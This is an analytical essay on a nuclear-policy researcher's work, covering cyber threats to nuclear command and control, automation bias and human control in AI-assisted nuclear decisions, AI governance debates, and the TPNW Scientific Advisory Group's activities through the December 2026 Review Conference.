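Nuclear command and control consists of the people, sensors, computers and communications a state uses to detect an attack and to order or withhold a nuclear launch. In the United States, satellites and radars watch for missiles. If they appear to show an attack, senior leaders and commands hold an emergency conference. The president makes the final decision, and any launch order goes out with codes that prove it is genuine.

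Under a rule called dual phenomenology, at least two independent kinds of sensor, such as a satellite and a radar, must confirm a warning before anyone acts on it. Suppose, for illustration, that satellites raise a false alarm on one day in 100, and radars do too. If they fail independently, both will raise a false alarm on the same day only once in 10,000 days, or about every 27 years. But if half of the satellites' false alarms come from something that also fools the radars, this will happen about once every 200 days. The rule therefore gives less protection when the sensors' errors share a cause, such as an attacker interfering with both.

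This was one of the main worries Unal and Lewis raised in *Cybersecurity of Nuclear Weapons Systems* (2018). Beyza Unal was a research fellow in Lewis's department and had worked for NATO. The two pointed out that engineers designed the first nuclear weapons systems when computers were primitive and gave little thought to malicious interference, and that governments had been adding digital parts ever since.

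False data could cause a nuclear war directly, if a leader with a few minutes to decide believed that missiles were coming. Doubt about a system is also dangerous. A government that discovers malicious software in its command system during a crisis may fear that its weapons will soon stop working, and be tempted to use them while it can. Stoutland and Pitts-Kiefer (2018) gave a similar example in *Nuclear Weapons in the New Cyber Age*, a study for the Nuclear Threat Initiative in Washington. Unal and Lewis added a case in which one state secretly disables another's weapons and neither government is frightened enough. Both take more risks, because the attacker knows that the weapons won't work and the victim still thinks they will.

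Unal and Lewis listed 13 areas that might be vulnerable. Four are communications: messages between command centres, messages between allies' command centres, messages from commanders to missiles and their launch platforms, and the data that missiles send back. Six are kinds of information that commanders and weapons depend on: intelligence analysis, weather data, the positions of launch platforms such as submarines, and targeting data from three sources. The last three are transport, laboratories and assembly plants, and autonomous robotic systems. Unal and Lewis were also concerned about the companies that supply parts and software, since a government may not know what it has bought.

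Their main recommendations were about people and procedures. They wanted more time for decisions, more people involved in them, more intelligence sharing, and hotlines between governments for cyber incidents. They also recommended that systems have backups, including non-digital ones, and that designers consider security from the start. They wanted leaders to take part in crisis simulations themselves instead of sending deputies. They acknowledged that governments have a conflict of interest, because a flaw that a state wants fixed at home may be useful against an enemy.

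Unal and Lewis also wanted planners to work through attack scenarios, and counted at least 18 for the nine nuclear states. They seem to have counted each state once as aggressor and once as defender. Pairing each state as aggressor with each of the other eight as defender gives 9 × 8 = 72 scenarios, excluding hackers and states without nuclear weapons.

Most of their evidence on command and control came from the United States, because other nuclear states publish so little. They did not rank the dangers and thought the probabilities were hard to quantify. They argued that new technology made old nuclear risks worse but was not itself the primary risk. Some of their sources are weak. For a Russian uncrewed submarine, for instance, they relied on a futurist's website and the Russian state outlet Sputnik.

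The paper describes attempted attacks as relatively likely and names criminals, terrorists and lone hackers as possible attackers alongside states. Two months later Unal (2018), in *Cyber Armageddon*, stressed that an attack on nuclear weapons systems would require "extraordinary state-level capabilities", including access to closed networks. The claims are compatible, since many people may attempt an attack that very few could carry out, but Unal's point is a useful corrective to the idea that a lone amateur could start a nuclear war.

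Stoutland and Pitts-Kiefer reached similar conclusions in September 2018, with advice from former officials and military leaders. They thought that technical defences alone could not provide enough confidence, and that cyber threats raised the risk of mistaken launch, unauthorised use and lost faith in deterrence. They also wanted longer decision times, and went further than Unal and Lewis by proposing international norms to restrict cyberattacks on nuclear weapons systems. The American government's review that year had called its command system "assured and effective". Stoutland and Pitts-Kiefer replied that this could be true only at a given moment, and preferred the gloomier findings of a 2013 Pentagon advisory board.

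The two studies agree, which is encouraging, but they are not fully independent. Both are mostly about the United States, and Stoutland and Pitts-Kiefer cited *Too Close for Comfort* for the 1980 false alarm. They also noted that nobody had publicly disclosed a cyberattack on nuclear weapons systems. Unal and Lewis cited press reports that the United States had sabotaged North Korean missile tests, but these were not official disclosures. The case for worrying therefore rested on known weaknesses and past accidents rather than on any confirmed attack.

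### Artificial intelligence

Unal and Lewis devoted only a few paragraphs to AI. They thought it might improve cybersecurity but "may also add new layers of complexity and risk". In future, governments might delegate decisions to systems that learn from experience instead of following pre-programmed responses. Relying too heavily on such systems could produce automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated system's output without questioning it. They thought both people and decision-making machines could have this bias. Careful monitoring might reduce it, but would require sceptical people and algorithms that can critically examine the information they receive.

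They concluded that humans should keep responsibility, because human judgment had been vital in past near misses. But the 2014 evidence doesn't establish how often people get such decisions wrong. Keeping a human in charge also doesn't solve the problem of automation bias, since that person is the one who has it. Petrov doubted his system's warning partly because it showed five missiles and he expected a real attack to involve far more. An officer whose system has been right for years and gives a plausible warning may be much less inclined to object. A human decision is a safeguard only if that person has time and some independent way to check the warning.

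Automation in nuclear command is older than modern AI. The Soviet Union built a backup command system called Perimeter. According to a retired Soviet colonel whom Unal and Lewis cited, it was never fully automatic and only a crew could carry out the launch order, though outsiders believed it could respond to an attack automatically.

Lewis returned to AI in June 2023, when some scientists and industry leaders were comparing its dangers to nuclear war and proposing an agency modelled on the IAEA. She and Yasmin Afina, by then a researcher at UNIDIR, disagreed in *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI* (Afina and Lewis, 2023). They wrote that there was no hard scientific evidence "at the moment" of an existential risk from AI, and that speculation about one was drawing attention away from harms already occurring, especially to minorities and people in poorer countries. They still thought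 the larger risks deserved careful study as evidence came in. AI has become far more capable since then, so their assessment should be read as applying to AI as it was in 2023.

Their technical argument was that controls on AI would be harder to verify than controls on nuclear weapons. A nuclear weapon requires special materials, such as plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to make and leave traces that inspectors can detect. AI is mostly software with many uses, and open-source models make it even harder to contain. They therefore preferred staged approval of products, as with medicines in the United States, and an international scientific body like the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change.

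The contrast is strong for finished AI models, which anyone can copy, but weaker for training the largest ones, which Afina and Lewis acknowledged can require heavy investment and supercomputers. Inspectors could in principle count the supercomputers. Afina and Lewis also overstated the nuclear side of the comparison, writing that fewer than 100 weapons could destroy the conditions for human habitation. Lewis and colleagues had been more careful in 2014, when they cited research that even a limited nuclear war might put up to two billion people at risk of starvation, and called the extreme scenario of a nuclear winter controversial.

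The 2023 article does not discuss AI in nuclear command and control, so the 2018 paper is a better guide to Lewis's views on that. Governments have since moved towards the 2018 paper's main conclusion. In November 2024 Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, Shanahan (2025), a retired American general, saw this agreement as part of a growing international consensus and thought that AI must never replace human judgment in authorising or carrying out a launch. Ford (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weaponry*, observed that most people who hear about AI and nuclear weapons think first of handing the launch decision to a machine.

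A promise about the launch decision does not settle what AI may do before it. A president could keep full control of the decision and still base it on a warning that an AI system had filtered or summarised, which is where automation bias would matter most. Most of the current disagreement is about these earlier steps. Williams, Lewis's co-author in 2014, hosted CSIS's *PONI Live Debate* (2025) on them in Washington. Lin (2025) saw benefits in using AI for planning and for predicting when equipment will need maintenance, but wanted governments to put avoiding catastrophe first. Lin also found that most recent writing on AI in nuclear weapons systems was negative, though this finding came from a single chatbot search and excluded articles by the American military.

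The Heritage Foundation, in *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons*, was more enthusiastic, and urged the American military to use large language models to understand how a conflict might escalate. Strategists have to anticipate an enemy's reactions in situations that have hardly ever occurred, and a model might suggest possibilities they had missed. But with so few precedents, there is very little data to check its answers against. Using it to generate questions seems much safer than relying on its predictions.

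Researchers were still working out rules for AI in nuclear weapons systems in 2026. In *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, Scharre and Depp (2026) revisited their 2024 argument that AI in the nuclear chain of command brings both opportunities and risks, as armed forces were using AI more. Participants in a February roundtable, whose findings appear in the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026), saw considerable room for governments to reduce the risks. SIPRI, where Lewis sits on the governing board, published proposals by Su, Wan and colleagues in *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (2025), though the board is not responsible for the institute's publications.

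American policy remained unclear. The Irregular Warfare Center found in *The Algorithm and the Bomb* that the government had not rescinded a Biden-era declaration on the responsible military use of AI. But the government's newer policy focused on winning the AI race and did not explain how civilian and military rules on AI should apply to nuclear command and control.

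## Advising the members of the nuclear ban treaty, 2023 to December 2026

In March 2023, while still at Chatham House, Lewis also began advising the members of the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons (TPNW) on science. The treaty grew out of the humanitarian argument she had helped to make. Its members promise never to develop, test, produce, acquire, possess, stockpile, use or threaten to use nuclear weapons, and never to let another country station them on their territory.

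At the United Nations in 2017, 122 countries agreed the text of the treaty, which took effect in January 2021. By 30 November 2026 it had 75 members and another 26 signatories that had not yet ratified it, according to UN News in *'Nuclear Weapons Do Not Make Us Safer'* (2026). Those 101 countries are a majority of the world's total, but at least 21 of the countries that backed the text in 2017 have still not signed. None of the nine nuclear-armed states (the United States, Russia, China, France, Britain, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea) has joined. Neither have the six countries that host American or Russian nuclear weapons, which would have to have them removed if they joined.

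A nuclear state can join the TPNW if it agrees to eliminate its weapons programme irreversibly and verifiably. The treaty's text, reprinted in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026), leaves the checking to an international authority that the members must designate. In September 2026 they were still discussing which body should do this and with what technology, as the Japanese campaigner Akira Kawasaki (2026) explained in a newsletter. Unlike the test ban negotiators, who designed a network of sensors along with the prohibition, the TPNW's negotiators left most of the verification for later, so its members need people who know about verification.

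### The Scientific Advisory Group

According to *The Scientific Advisory Group for the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons* (Lewis and Mian, 2025), the TPNW is the first nuclear weapons treaty whose members have set up a scientific advisory group. The treaty banning chemical weapons has long had one, which is especially useful to governments with few specialists of their own. Researchers at Princeton University proposed the TPNW group in 2019, and the treaty's members agreed to it at their first meeting, in Vienna in 2022. The group reports to members on scientific developments, answers their technical questions, assesses proposed ways of carrying out the treaty, and builds links with other scientists and with communities harmed by nuclear weapons.

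Member states nominated the experts, and Juan Ramón de la Fuente of Mexico, who was to preside over the states' next meeting, appointed 15 of them, effective 8 February 2023. They serve as individuals, and their fields include nuclear physics, verification, meteorology and public health. They first met on 1 March 2023 and elected Lewis and Zia Mian co-chairs, according to the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs. Mian, a physicist, co-directs Princeton's Program on Science and Global Security. The other 13 members are A K M Raushan Kabir Zoardar, André Johann Buys, Bashillah Bt. Baharuddin, Bwarenaba Kautu, Erlan Batyrbekov, Gerardo Suárez Reynoso, Ivana Nikolic Hughes, Jans Fromow-Guerra, Kouamé Rémi Adjoumani, Moritz Kütt, Noël Francis Stott, Petra Seibert and Sébastien Philippe.

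The group is not neutral on whether to ban nuclear weapons. Mian and Philippe co-wrote the 2019 proposal to create it, and when it recruited a pilot network of outside scientists, it asked them to declare no conflict of interest with the treaty's aims. Its reports are best read as expert advice to one side of an argument. Much of their factual material is easy to check because it comes from published estimates.

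The Scientific Advisory Group met 12 times between November 2023 and December 2024, with ten of the meetings held entirely online, according to its *Report of the Scientific Advisory Group on its annual activities* (2025). Austria and New Zealand helped pay for the in-person meetings, and Princeton managed the money. The members re-elected both co-chairs in March 2024.

Kazakhstan and Kiribati, where nuclear states once tested weapons, wanted the group's help in deciding who counts as a victim of testing and what counts as contamination. A subgroup worked on defining a nuclear weapons programme, since inspectors can't confirm that a programme is gone without a definition of one. Warheads are obviously part of a programme, but it's less clear what should happen to a laboratory that once designed them or a reactor that made their plutonium. In early 2025, *Key Findings and Recommendations from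 the TPNW Scientific Advisory Group* (Mian and Kütt, 2025) still listed the end point of elimination among the matters that needed clarifying.

### A UN study of nuclear war

The group's clearest success began with its first substantive publication, the *Report of the Scientific Advisory Group* (2023). The report recommended that treaty members ask the UN General Assembly for a new study of how a nuclear war would affect the climate, the environment and society over the following weeks and decades. The UN had last completed such a study in 1988. Since then, climate models have improved greatly and the world economy has come to depend much more on long supply chains. The group wanted the study to examine how one kind of damage might lead to another, such as failed harvests causing trade and health care to collapse.

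Ireland and New Zealand, both members of the treaty, introduced the resolution for the study in 2024. Its 48 sponsors included Norway and Switzerland, which have not joined the treaty. France, Russia and Britain cast the only votes against it, though the other six nuclear-armed states did not necessarily all support it.

The UN set up the panel of 21 scientists in July 2025. The panel consulted governments, experts and campaigners in New York on 30 April 2026 and will report to the General Assembly in 2027. Human Rights Now's *Report on the Side Event at the 2026 NPT Review Conference II* (2026) describes the consultation. The advisory group deserves a good part of the credit for turning a recommendation into a working panel in under two years, though the idea was already about ten years old and diplomats had to win the votes. No source separates Lewis's contribution from that of her colleagues.

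Good independent evidence supported the need for a study. The US Congress had asked the country's National Academies to review how the government analyses the risk of nuclear war, and the reviewers saw classified material. According to the group's *Update to the 2023 report of the Scientific Advisory Group* (2025), the reviewers called the American modelling "partial" because it covered blast and some immediate casualties but left out economic, social and political effects.

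The panel's findings will not settle the dispute over deterrence, because the panel is studying only how bad a nuclear war would be, and the risk also depends on how likely one is. The group thought the available data too limited for a meaningful estimate of the chance of nuclear use in an actual conflict. It cited reports that American intelligence had put the chance of Russian nuclear use in Ukraine at 50% or higher in late 2022. Russia did not use a nuclear weapon, but that alone doesn't show whether the estimate was reasonable.

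Defenders of deterrence could also accept a grim report, because a more destructive nuclear war gives states a stronger reason not to start one. But deterrence would then have to be more reliable to justify the risk. If a war would kill ten times as many people as governments assume, its yearly probability must be ten times lower to keep the expected number of deaths the same.

### Military exercises and old test sites

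The 2025 update put the world's total at about 12,300 warheads, up from 12,120 a year earlier. The long decline had stopped, although the total was still less than half the number the Weapons of Mass Destruction Commission had counted in 2006.

Some of the proposals that followed were close to Lewis's earlier work. The group suggested that treaty members commission research on inadvertent nuclear use and its connection with military exercises. An exercise can look like preparation for an attack, and a government that already fears an attack may mistake the exercise for one. The group wanted members to consider calling for more openness about nuclear exercises, limits on them, and a halt to them in regions where nuclear states are in a crisis. Its historical evidence was Lewis's 2014 report, *Too Close for Comfort*, so the proposals applied her research but did not independently support it.

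A halt to exercises during a crisis is hard to ask for, because governments most want to show that their forces are ready when they feel threatened. Advance notice is more realistic. It takes little effort and makes an innocent exercise easier to recognise, though an aggressor could also announce an exercise as cover for an attack.

The group also suggested that members consider how a treaty on no first use, which China had proposed in 2024, might help the TPNW. The TPNW forbids any use of nuclear weapons, while a state that promises not to use them first can still keep them. The group therefore seems to have been willing, like Lewis in most of her earlier work, to take partial measures on the way to abolition. Its only comment on artificial intelligence in the update was to welcome the agreement between Biden and Xi on human control.

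The proposals on contamination were more concrete. Britain carried out nine nuclear tests and the United States 24 on Kiritimati and Malden, two islands in what is now Kiribati. Nobody has done a comprehensive study of the long-term effects on health there, and the last survey of radioactivity was more than 20 years ago. Britain stated in 2023 that it had reviewed the contamination from its own tests and that any necessary clean-up had been done. But it has not released significant primary measurements, so outsiders cannot check this.

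Kazakhstan's programme is better funded, and its National Nuclear Centre has mapped contamination at the former Soviet test site at Semipalatinsk. The centre estimates that about 8,400 square kilometres need remediation under national law. The group suggested that the IAEA could study Kiribati, since it has already examined other test sites. The choice of method matters because recent work coordinated by the IAEA raised doubts about surveys that average local samples, which can miss small, highly radioactive particles.

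### The appeal to scientists

On 6 August 2025, 80 years after the bombing of Hiroshima, the group issued a statement on the responsibility of scientists. It referred to the Franck Report of June 1945, in which scientists on the American bomb project warned their government of an arms race and urged international control. Their warning proved correct, but the United States still bombed Hiroshima two months after the report.

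In 1995 Hans Bethe, who had led the theoretical work on the first atomic bombs, called on scientists everywhere to stop "creating, developing, improving and manufacturing further nuclear weapons". The statement supported his appeal and also asked scientists to help the UN panel, study the harm done by testing and develop ways to verify disarmament.

A boycott would work unevenly. A physicist in Britain or the United States can refuse weapons work and find another job, but one in North Korea probably can't. If only scientists in freer countries withheld their skills, those countries would fall behind, and their governments would have reason to pay the remaining weapons scientists more. The request for help with verification avoids this problem because better inspection methods are useful to every side. It also suits Lewis's career much better, because she never worked on weapons and so had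 no such work to give up.

### Lewis's position and the dispute over the treaty

In 2022, before she joined the group, Lewis told the New Statesman that the hardest part of her career had been watching arms control treaties being destroyed "through non-compliance and political posturing". She was grateful for the TPNW because it signified hope when the nuclear threat was growing again. Asked what policy Britain should scrap, she chose its refusal to attend TPNW meetings and conferences on the humanitarian impact of nuclear weapons. She wanted Britain to go as an observer, as other NATO countries had, because observers can listen and speak without joining the treaty. She also wanted more effort on multilateral disarmament, but was not asking Britain to give up its nuclear weapons unilaterally.

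This request is modest, but Britain has since moved further from meeting it by voting against the UN study. Britain is also replacing its nuclear-armed submarines and developing a new warhead. More treaties have ended, including New START, which expired in February 2026 without a successor. American and Russian strategic arsenals now have no binding limits for the first time since 1972.

The nuclear-armed states' main objection to the TPNW is that it is incompatible with deterrence. The United States, Britain and France made this argument in a joint statement when the treaty was agreed in 2017, and said they never intended to join. NATO has not changed its position on deterrence since. In June 2026 its nuclear planning group said that the alliance's nuclear forces preserve peace, prevent coercion and deter aggression, in a Statement quoted by the lawyers' association IALANA (2026). Opponents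 also argue that a ban without any nuclear-armed members will not remove any warheads, and that it could weaken the NPT by giving governments a rival treaty to support.

The opponents have been right so far about warheads, but their argument about the NPT is weaker. Lewis and Mian reply that the TPNW is a step towards meeting the NPT's commitment to negotiate disarmament. The NPT's problems also have other causes. Its 2026 review conference was the third in a row to end without agreement, and the first of the three, in 2015, took place before the TPNW existed. IPS reported that nuclear-armed states at the 2026 conference praised the NPT as a "cornerstone" but seldom acknowledged the TPNW.

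Supporters of the treaty respond that deterrence is unlikely to prevent nuclear use forever. Xolisa Mabhongo, the South African ambassador who presided over the TPNW's first Review Conference, found it incredible that states could keep nuclear weapons forever and never use them, even by accident. He is right if the risk stays constant, because even a small yearly risk adds up over centuries. But governments could reduce that risk with the kinds of measures Lewis has recommended since 2014. A full answer would also have to compare the risk of nuclear use with the risk of major wars in a world without nuclear weapons, which nobody knows how to estimate.

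### The first Review Conference and Lewis's present roles

The Review Conference met in New York from 30 November to 4 December 2026. It adopted a political declaration and nine decisions by consensus, according to Arete News' *Nuclear weapons ban advances victim aid as powers remain outside* (2026). Governments agreed to create an international mechanism to help victims of nuclear use and testing, but put off setting up a trust fund to pay for it.

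The treaty's members called deterrence a "fallacy" in their declaration, Jiji Press reported in *1st Nuke Ban Treaty Review Conference Closes with Joint Declaration* (2026). In 2010, Lewis and her co-authors had argued more cautiously that deterrence was unproven. The members' consensus is less impressive than it sounds, because the governments that believe in deterrence have not joined the treaty.

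The conference also had to decide the future of the Scientific Advisory Group. The group's founding terms, reproduced in Mexico's *Review process of the mandate and terms of reference* (2025), set it up only until the first Review Conference, which could then renew it. Kawasaki expected the conference to redefine the group's role and replace or reappoint its members. The group had planned a new report for the conference, covering the same subjects as its 2025 update. Early news coverage focused on the declaration and help for victims, and it is not yet clear what the conference decided about the group or what part Lewis played. Her appointment ran until the conference's last day, 4 December, so she may no longer be co-chair.

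Lewis now works as an independent consultant in Cork. The encyclopedia biography lists her on SIPRI's governing board and on a board that advises the European Union's special envoy for space, but it gives no dates for either seat, so she may no longer hold them. In January 2024 she received a 2023 Presidential Distinguished Service Award from Ireland for her work in education, science and innovation.
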